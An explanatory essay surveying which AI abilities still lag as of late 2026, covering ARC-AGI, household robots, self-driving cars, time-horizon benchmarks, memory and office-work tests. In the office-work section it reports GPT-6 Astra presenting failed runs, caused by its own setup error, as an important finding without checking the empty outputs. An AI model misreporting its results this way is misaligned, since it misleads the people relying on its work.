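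ARC-AGI fits the loose form of AI-completeness better than Go does, but its three versions do not measure a single ability that a model either has or lacks. DeepSeek's model scores well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2 and solves almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, though its setup may explain part of the difference.

### Do critics move the goal?

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. People call this the AI effect, or moving the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is a clear example. In 1979 he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would do more than play chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't.

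Hofstadter did change his standard for general intelligence, but he was right to. Deep Blue could only play chess, so he had to either give up the belief that chess needs general intelligence or deny the obvious fact that Deep Blue lacked it. Chollet defends this kind of revision in general. Critics had inferred general ability from skill because the inference works for people, but it fails for a machine that gets the skill in another way.

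This defence is weaker when the successful system is broad. If a model translates, solves pronoun puzzles, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games, a critic can't dismiss each success by pointing to everything else the model can't do. The critic has to name something the model still gets wrong, preferably before the next model is released.

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it writes that it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It also acknowledges that it wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people to learn a game, even when they eventually won. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels it was compared on, and about half as many on average. The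 human figures came from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize still does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, passing them does not settle whether a model is generally intelligent. The years of low scores were also not good evidence that machines lacked general intelligence, so critics who cited those scores can't consistently use this objection now.

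ARC Prize's definition also allows the goal to be changed, because "efficiently" could refer to moves or to money. GPT-6 Astra uses fewer moves than people but costs far more. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human players.

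## Are physical skills still the hardest?

Moravec's claim was about seeing and moving, and his paradox still looks strongest in physical work, which Go, translation and the ARC-AGI puzzles don't require. In late 2026, AI systems prove open conjectures in mathematics, while one of the most reliable home robots takes about two minutes to fold a shirt. But robots improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, and how they improved is evidence of what had been holding them back.

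### How a robot model learns from demonstrations

Engineers used to program a robot's movements by hand. Most new household robots learn from examples instead. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls several kinds of robot arm. It works roughly like this:

1. A person does a task through the robot by remote control. A computer records the camera images, the position of every joint and the commands that moved the robot.
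2. People label the recording with the task ("clean the kitchen"), the current step ("open the fridge door"), a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The computer adds how long the attempt took.
3. Engineers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and attach a smaller network that produces movements. Together they have about 5 billion parameters.
4. In training, the model receives the images, joint positions and labels from one moment of a recording and has to produce the next 50 movement commands. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded commands more probable.
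5. When the robot works, its instructions ask for a fast, top-quality attempt without mistakes. A second model can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, takes new images and produces 50 more. Most of the robots do this two or three times a second.

The labels matter because demonstrators work in different ways. If half of them pick up a shirt by the left shoulder and half by the right, a model that averages the two will reach for the collar. Ai and colleagues trained their robot on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and then on all of them, with and without labels for speed and quality. The robot kept improving with the labels, even though the added recordings were worse, but without them more recordings could hurt its performance.

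### Laundry, dishes and unfamiliar homes

Laundry is the best-measured household task, and it is hard because cloth bends, covers parts of itself and rarely lies the same way twice. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine that the French startup Gobano Robotics built only to fold white towels in an industrial laundry. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the American startup Sunday reports testing a more general robot, Memo, on clothes in rooms the robot had never been in.

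| Robot | Conditions | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano | White towels, one 18-hour shift | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's output |
| Memo | 785 garments of nine types, unfamiliar rooms | 99.1% | Median of 2 min 13 s a garment |
| π0.7 | Shirts, on a robot with no laundry recordings of its own | 80% | Not given |

Gobano's robot folded towels at 68% of a worker's pace, so in its 18 hours it folded as many as a person would in about 12. Memo is much slower than a person, though speed matters less when nobody is waiting for the clothes. Memo's test left out socks, bras and underwear. Of the finished folds, 98.3% earned at least four stars out of five for neatness.

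That autumn, the company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes without training it on any of them. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 rounds of folding, and that nobody controlled it remotely for 99.8% of the working time. At the speed measured in July, an average round of 15 garments would take about 35 minutes, and all the rounds together about 72 hours, with less than ten minutes of remote control. The 99.8% shows that Memo could work largely alone in ordinary homes, but it doesn't measure how well Memo folded, since a robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone stepping in.

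Results are weaker for a wider range of chores. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it three to six instructions in a row for chores such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. Across all their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks it had practised, and 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or on a robot new to the task. Even at 90% per instruction, a robot would complete six in a row only 53% of the time.

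The robot couldn't manage long, unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request. But a person could talk it through the steps, and a model trained on those spoken instructions then did about as well without the person. Teaching a robot this way takes much less work than recording new movements for every job.

Evidence on dishwashing consists mostly of demonstrations. In November 2025 Memo moved dishes from a table into a dishwasher, a job with dozens of separate actions, according to eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores*. A demonstration shows that a robot can do something once, and Sunday has not tested dish loading on anything like the scale of its 785-garment test. Companies also sell robots for chores that the robots can't do alone. Neo, a home robot, does some of its chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it,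 according to DeGeurin.

### Brooks: robots lack the data of touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that the most heavily funded approach, training human-shaped robots on videos of people using their hands, would fail. He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which planned to use this approach.

People who expect robots to learn physical skills from large amounts of data point to speech, images and text, where networks learned this way. Brooks replies that engineers first prepared the data for those networks by splitting sound into frequency bands, arranging pixels in a grid and cutting text into pieces of words. They could do so partly because people had spent a long time working out how to send speech, pictures and writing over long distances. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

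Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Video of her hands would show their movements but not the pressures that guided them. Brooks concludes that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

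The film shows that touch helps, but the woman still lit the match. She also had no time to practise with numb fingers, whereas a robot can learn from the start with the sensors it has. One reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and that nobody without touch can find the right object in a bag they can't see into. Cameras can't easily replace touch in that task.

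Another reader pointed out that language models had also seemed to lack the essential data, because they had only words and no contact with the things words refer to. Yet they learned to use language well, which Brooks admits surprised him. The comparison is a reason not to be certain that touch is indispensable, but language models had an enormous supply of text, and robots have no comparable supply of data.

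Robots' success with laundry does not settle the argument. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had already noted that folding suits robots that lack a sense of touch. It takes little force and only a simple pinch, errors of one to three centimetres do no harm, and a camera can check the grip. Sunday also trained Memo on data from sensor-equipped hardware that people used for everyday tasks, so Memo's success does not show that robots can learn such tasks from video alone.

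### Goldberg: a gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded a company that makes package-sorting robots, thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he asks how long that will take.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to go through all the text and images used to train a large model. Text alone gives a similar figure. A large language model of 2024 might train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings and had taken a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

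He considers three ways to get data faster.

- Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre in how two surfaces touch can decide whether a glass falls.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional hand movements from flat pictures.
- Robots that already do useful work can record it. His own company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

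Goldberg prefers the last of these. He recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, so that robots soon become reliable enough to use and can then collect data as they work. The Robot Report contrasts this with the views of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to be able to do surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

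The estimate of 100,000 years is a good measure of the gap in 2025 but a poor forecast, because nobody expects the collection rate to stay the same. If the stock of robot data doubled every year, it would close the gap in 17 years, and if it grew tenfold a year, in five. Companies could also narrow the gap by hiring more remote operators. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, so at $20 an hour the wages would come to $17.5 billion. The robots would cost extra, and thousands of operators repeating the same few tasks would not produce the variety that text has. Still, the largest technology companies could afford it if they were confident it would work.

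Robots may not need 100,000 years of recordings either. They start from models that have already learned about objects from the web, and Memo reached 99% on laundry with far less recorded data.

### The robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, which he called the Humanoid Olympic Games. He graded them bronze, silver and gold, and expected robots to need years to complete them. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. They washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and opened a lock with a key.

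Spreading peanut butter and turning a key test Brooks's argument better than folding does, because both depend on force. The company's models use only camera images and joint positions, and its robots have simple two-finger grippers, so some force-sensitive tasks are possible without anything like a human sense of touch. But the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. The company had also trained them mostly on recordings of robots at work, while Brooks mainly criticized training on video of people. The results don't refute his broader claim that robots need touch to match people at all manual work.

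The experiment is also relevant to Goldberg's gap. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, because the model had already learned from many other robot tasks. Physical Intelligence gave the same recordings to a model that knew images and text but had no earlier robot training. That model never succeeded and got 9% of the way through a task on average, compared with 72% for the full model. Experience with some physical tasks evidently carried over to others. If that continues, each new chore will need fewer hours of data as the total amount of robot data grows.

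The company failed at two of the gold-medal tasks because of mechanical problems that more data would not have fixed. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

By April 2026, π0.7 nearly matched the specially trained models on several of these tasks, including the sandwich, without extra training for each one. Holson has set harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. In one, the robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door that the robot must open. In another, the robot takes a bag of rubbish out through a door, down two or three steps and through a gate, then pulls the bin to the kerb.

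### Self-driving cars

Driving also combines perception and movement, but it is easier to automate than housework in two ways. A car needs no hands, only control of steering, acceleration and braking, which engineers solved long ago. Cars can also record data whenever someone drives them. The main disadvantage is that a driving mistake can kill someone.

Around 2016, many people in the industry expected driverless cars by about 2020. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022. Tesla started a small service in Austin in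 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. The forecasts were roughly right about when a car could first carry passengers without a human driver, but they badly underestimated how long it would take to do so almost anywhere.

Rare situations explain much of the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation on the road, and each happens once every 10 million miles. Together they would happen once every 10,000 miles, so a typical American driver would face about one a year.

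| Miles driven by the test fleet | Kinds of surprise never yet met | Miles between new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 37% | 27,000 |
| 50 million | 0.7% | 1.5 million |

After a million miles, a fleet has encountered nearly everything that happens on a normal day but only a tenth of the surprises. Its engineers would still have a lot of work left, even though passengers would report smooth rides. Real roads are harder than this example because some surprises are much rarer than others and take even longer to appear.

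One such surprise came in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year.

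Self-driving cars, unlike laundry robots, also need a long safety record. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND used a figure of about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in a 2016 analysis. If self-driving cars were exactly that deadly, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−1.09n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers.

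Waymo said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Waymo's researchers found that over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. The insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

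These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they show that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. There isn't enough data yet to tell whether they also cause fewer deaths, since human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. The results also come only from cities that Waymo chose.

People still handle some of the rare situations. Brooks points out that "self-driving" once meant that a person only had to choose the destination, and now means that nobody sits in the driver's seat, while staff elsewhere watch and occasionally step in. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could handle a dark light, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. This remote help works well when surprises come one at a time, but during the power cut there were so many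 requests at once that cars were left waiting in traffic.

### Which explanation fits?

Scarce data is the best-supported explanation for why housework is still hard for robots. The robotics company Sunday trained versions of its model on different amounts of general data, gave each the same final training on laundry, and tested each one 50 times in familiar and unfamiliar settings.

| Share of the general data | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
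|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The robot and the final training stayed the same, so the general data made the difference. Without that data, the robot could fold in the rooms where it had practised but almost nowhere else. The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and we can't tell from one task whether general data would help as much with others, such as plumbing. The variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

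If success at unfamiliar tasks keeps rising as companies add hours of varied data, data was the main shortage. If it levels off, the next step is to check how well people do with the same robot. Ai and colleagues had ten experienced operators fold shirts with a robot they had never used for that task. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. All of the operators would have done better with their own hands, so the robot's body, its senses or the unfamiliar controls must account for most of the shortfall. Letting the operators practise would show how much of it comes from the controls. Adding touch sensors without adding hours of data would test Brooks's view directly.

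Evolutionary age is worse at predicting the order in which robots gain physical skills. Walking and balance are far older than fine work with the hands, so on the evolutionary view robots should have mastered them later. But legged robots were running and doing backflips while robots still struggled to handle towels because, as Goldberg describes, engineers could generate good practice data in simulation for legs but not for hands. A defender of the evolutionary view can answer that robots still walk worse than people, and Brooks agrees that they do. Today's humanoids stay upright by pumping in energy through stiff legs, and he advises people to keep three metres away from a full-sized one.

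The harm mistakes can cause explains slow progress best in the case of driving. Hardware was not the obstacle, and data was less scarce than in housework, yet more than a decade passed between impressive demonstrations and large services. If the same explanation holds in homes, robots should be doing laundry unsupervised, where one failure in a hundred means a crumpled shirt, well before anyone lets an equally skilled robot cook on a gas stove or lift an old person out of bed. If robots start doing all these jobs at about the same time, the harm from mistakes mattered less than it now seems to.

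How long ago a skill evolved may still explain why machines need so much data to learn it. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps 50 hours, with a brain already prepared by evolution and childhood, while Waymo's cars needed millions of miles.

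## Which mental abilities still lag in 2026?

Robots lag in physical work, but much paid work can be done entirely on a computer. AI has largely caught up in two kinds of that work, mathematics and programming.

In 2026, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures, including the cycle double cover conjecture and, in November, the Riemann hypothesis. Benchmark scores also rose quickly. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. But even if no model could have solved the faulty problems before they were corrected, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise.

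Software ability is harder to score because models become too capable for the tests. The research group METR gives people and models the same tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length by how long it takes the people who succeed, then fits a curve to estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on had become harder to measure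 as they improved.

A horizon of two hours does not mean a model can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score them. Models did much worse when METR, in follow-up work, judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

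AI abilities in mathematics and software do not advance together either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and computes separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

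### How two predictions have done

Erdil predicted in December 2024 that machines would take over mathematics, science and software long before plumbing or surgery. He was right about mathematics and software, and the mathematics prediction is more impressive because he made it despite a shortage of good data.

He also put AI research in the early group, and the record there is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt by any recent model achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

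The human baseline in that test is demanding. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, so the models had to match a success rather than an average researcher's typical attempt. A single paper is also a small sample. Still, 15% is far below the results in mathematics, and Erdil's theory does not explain the difference, because both kinds of work are recent in evolutionary terms and in both the best people are far ahead of the rest.

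Narayanan's account explains this pair better. He expects AI to do best where answers are easy to verify, as proofs are. Researchers can also check a new training technique, but each check means training a model, which costs money and takes time. His broader remark that superhuman reasoning is a myth may still hold for law or medicine, but in 2026 it has become hard to defend for mathematics.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

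Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, which cover more than mathematics and software. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people large collections of tests. When scores on several tests rise and fall together, those tests count as measures of one broad ability. In the table, each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 stands for a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

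| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
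| Storing new memories | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Pick out a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. All of the gain came from seven abilities, with nearly two thirds from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points.

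The total score is a poor guide to what a model can be used for. If GPT-5 had a perfect memory for new events, its score would rise by only ten points, but working with it would be very different. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. But if the weakest part sets the limit, an average is the wrong way to combine the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter cites a less severe rule that penalises uneven profiles and cuts GPT-5 from 57% to about 24%.

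Categories borrowed from people may also not suit machines. The theory groups tests by how scores vary among humans, and a machine's abilities need not correlate in the same way. Someone who can follow a complicated story can nearly always recall it the next day, but GPT-5 could follow one without being able to recall it later. A few sample tasks per ability may therefore test a person fairly but a model poorly, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want evaluators to keep changing the questions.

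GPT-5 is old by the standards of late 2026, and some of its zeros must be out of date. It scored zero on adaptation, which the test measures with a card game where the player must infer a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The newest models do something similar in nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Both models also scored zero for inventing facts, a problem that seems to matter less than it did. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) says that Claude Fable 5.2's weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That is one experienced user's judgment of one model, and his definition leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

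### Shapes and screens

GPT-5 earned its four points for vision by getting half the marks for perception and two of the three for generating pictures and video. It got none for visual reasoning, which involves mentally rotating a shape, identifying which flat pattern folds into a cube, or tracing the path that closes a suitcase zip. In newer tests by Tan and colleagues, models could also only guess at mental rotation.

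A model can score high on ARC-AGI even if its visual perception is poor. The puzzles are coloured grids, but a program can pass them to the model as rows of numbers, so the model can solve them without seeing anything.

Of the gaps in this area, mental rotation comes closest to a stall. The evolutionary view predicts this, since animals were finding their way around solid objects long before anyone did algebra, but it doesn't explain why machines learned to recognise objects, an equally old ability, years ago. A lack of data is also unconvincing as an explanation, because a computer can draw and correctly label millions of rotated shapes for almost no money. Either current networks are badly suited to the task or developers have not bothered with it, as few customers pay for mental rotation. If nobody has tried hard, the flat score reflects neglect rather than a stall. An inexpensive way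 to distinguish these explanations could be to train a current model on drawn shapes and then test it on photographs of furniture.

**Computer use.** Hendrycks and colleagues thought weak visual reasoning would also limit agents, the AI systems that operate software on their own. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine benchmarks. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of about one to three hours or more, which doubled every two to six months. When a model had to look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, its horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter. Driving improved by far the most slowly, with its horizon doubling in about 20 months.

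Despite the 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizon, the screen tasks were improving at about the same rate as the others. At one doubling every four months, 40-fold growth takes 21 months and 100-fold growth takes 27, so models that worked from a screen were about two years behind models that worked in text. A forecaster who looked only at the short horizon could easily have mistaken this delay for a stall. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, which would mean delays of several years in some fields even if every field improves equally fast.

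Scores since then are consistent with a narrowing gap between machines and people in computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. People completed about 72% of the tasks on the original OSWorld, from 2024, but OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, so these figures don't establish that machines have caught up.

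### Remembering yesterday

The zeros for storing memories are the most striking scores in the profile. The tasks are everyday ones that an educated adult does with a few slips, such as remembering the name of someone they met yesterday, repeating a grocery list later in the day, recounting the plot of a film from last weekend, and laying out a balance sheet to the standard the team agreed on this week.

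A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so developers put old conversations, documents and notes back into the text the model reads before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use one strong ability to hide the lack of another.

One objection to treating reliance on notes as a weakness is that people rely on them too. A doctor who reads a patient's file before an appointment is no worse a doctor for it. An employer who gets good work has no reason to care whether an AI system's memory is in its parameters or in a folder. Most definitions of general intelligence concern what a single system can do, and a folder of notes can be part of that system.

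Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the workaround takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes about 40,000 words in a working day. A model with room for a million words could hold 25 of those days in full, but an employee with five years in the job has worked more than 1,200. A standard transformer also compares each piece of text with every earlier one, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Context Rot*, a study by Kelly Hong mentioned on her Epoch AI profile page, shows how models also get worse as their inputs grow longer.

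Notes avoid the length problem, but whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. Even in the short games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 16 points lower when it had to rely on its own notes, though it still scored above 80%. Tools therefore seem to make up for a good part of the missing memory, and better tools seem to make up for more of it.

They probably cannot supply skill that nobody can put into words. A new salesperson learns to hear when a customer has lost interest, but a page of notes about it would not help a colleague much. To gain this kind of skill, the system itself has to change with experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, similar to a method called LoRA. A layer of a language model is mostly a large table of numbers, say 4,096 by 4,096. LoRA keeps that table fixed and adds the product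 of two thin tables to it, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training changes only the thin tables, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original.

Engineers usually train such an add-on once and then freeze it. To work as a memory, it would have to take in new experience every day without damaging what the model already knew, and there would have to be a way to select which experiences to store.

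Whether progress on memory has stalled depends on what counts as memory. Storage inside the model scored zero in both 2023 and 2025, which looks like a stall, but two measurements are little evidence of a trend, and a score of zero can't show small improvements. For the complete system, including its notes and files, the gap is closing. Of the lagging abilities, memory best fits the view that a specific ingredient is missing, though it is unclear how much work depends on that ingredient.

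### Getting better at a job

Continual learning requires more than memory. A person who has done a job for a year remembers what happened and also does the job better. A score from a single day can't measure that improvement, however hard the task is, so the natural test would be to give people and models the same unfamiliar job for several weeks and compare how fast each improves.

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people it hires who are new to each project, like a new employee or a freelancer. It warns that they probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. The same model would therefore look weaker when compared with an employee of several years, especially in jobs where experience matters most. For example, if a job takes a newcomer four hours and a specialist who knows the code one hour, a model with a four-hour horizon measured against newcomers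 would have a one-hour horizon measured against specialists.

Learning from examples within a single task is a weaker form of the same ability, and models still have trouble with it when the pattern is a matter of taste. Epoch AI's staff asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the organisation's style. The model produced a chart with too much information, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple one from the same request. The examples were in the model's context, so a lack of storage can't explain the failure.

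The gap in continual learning is hard to explain. Part of the cause is that models' parameters are frozen after training. Another part may be a lack of feedback, such as thousands of judgments about which of two charts a good designer would prefer. Companies could pay to collect such judgments. If models trained on them could then pick up a house style from a few examples, the problem would have been the missing feedback rather than how models learn.

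### Judgment in unfamiliar work

The chart came from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the most careful recent test of AI on ordinary office work. Six models tried 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against requirements they would also apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could delegate the task to AI.

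Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with an average of 65%. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to decide what mattered. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. That mistake would have lowered a model's score from 80% to about 62%. GPT-6 Astra presented the failures as an important finding about the models without first looking at the empty answers, as a careful researcher would have done.

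*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a new round of tests in November, less than six weeks after the first report. Again no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

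The model that completed no tasks still met 82% of the requirements, so counting only completed tasks hides a lot of progress. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 82%, it would do so about once in seven. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier ones first. Still, Anthropic's model halved its shortfall from one version to the next, which does not look like a stall, while OpenAI's score did not change.

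The human baseline is less reliable than the grading. The 100% mark is the standard an employer demands, and employees' first drafts do not always meet it either. Models compare better against a lower standard, as they did against transcribers of phone calls. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but fell short of what Epoch AI expects from its own staff. Hong and colleagues had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch AI has partly automated it. Models will keep failing any test that drops the tasks they have mastered.

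Other tests of paid work use different baselines and find a similar pattern.

| Test | Standard for success | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as a paid freelancer's work | 2.5% of projects (best agent, 2025) | "Substantially more" |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | What Epoch AI expects of staff | 65% of requirements (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
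| ORGWorld | A simulated nine-hour workday completed within the rules | none | 69.6% of days (December 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The first result was six successes out of 240 projects, and nearly half of the failures were due to work below a professional standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do far better than their predecessors. ORGWorld puts a model through simulated days in an organisation where its responsibilities change and it works without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 the best result, 69.6%, and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. We can't call the top score good or bad until people have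 worked through the same simulated days, but the spread between models shows how quickly the leaders have moved ahead.

All this suggests that scarce feedback explains the lag. Making many decisions in a row is not the obstacle by itself. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game requires long-term planning, but every run ends in a clear win or loss. The same models are bad at choosing research questions, a choice that nobody can score as easily.

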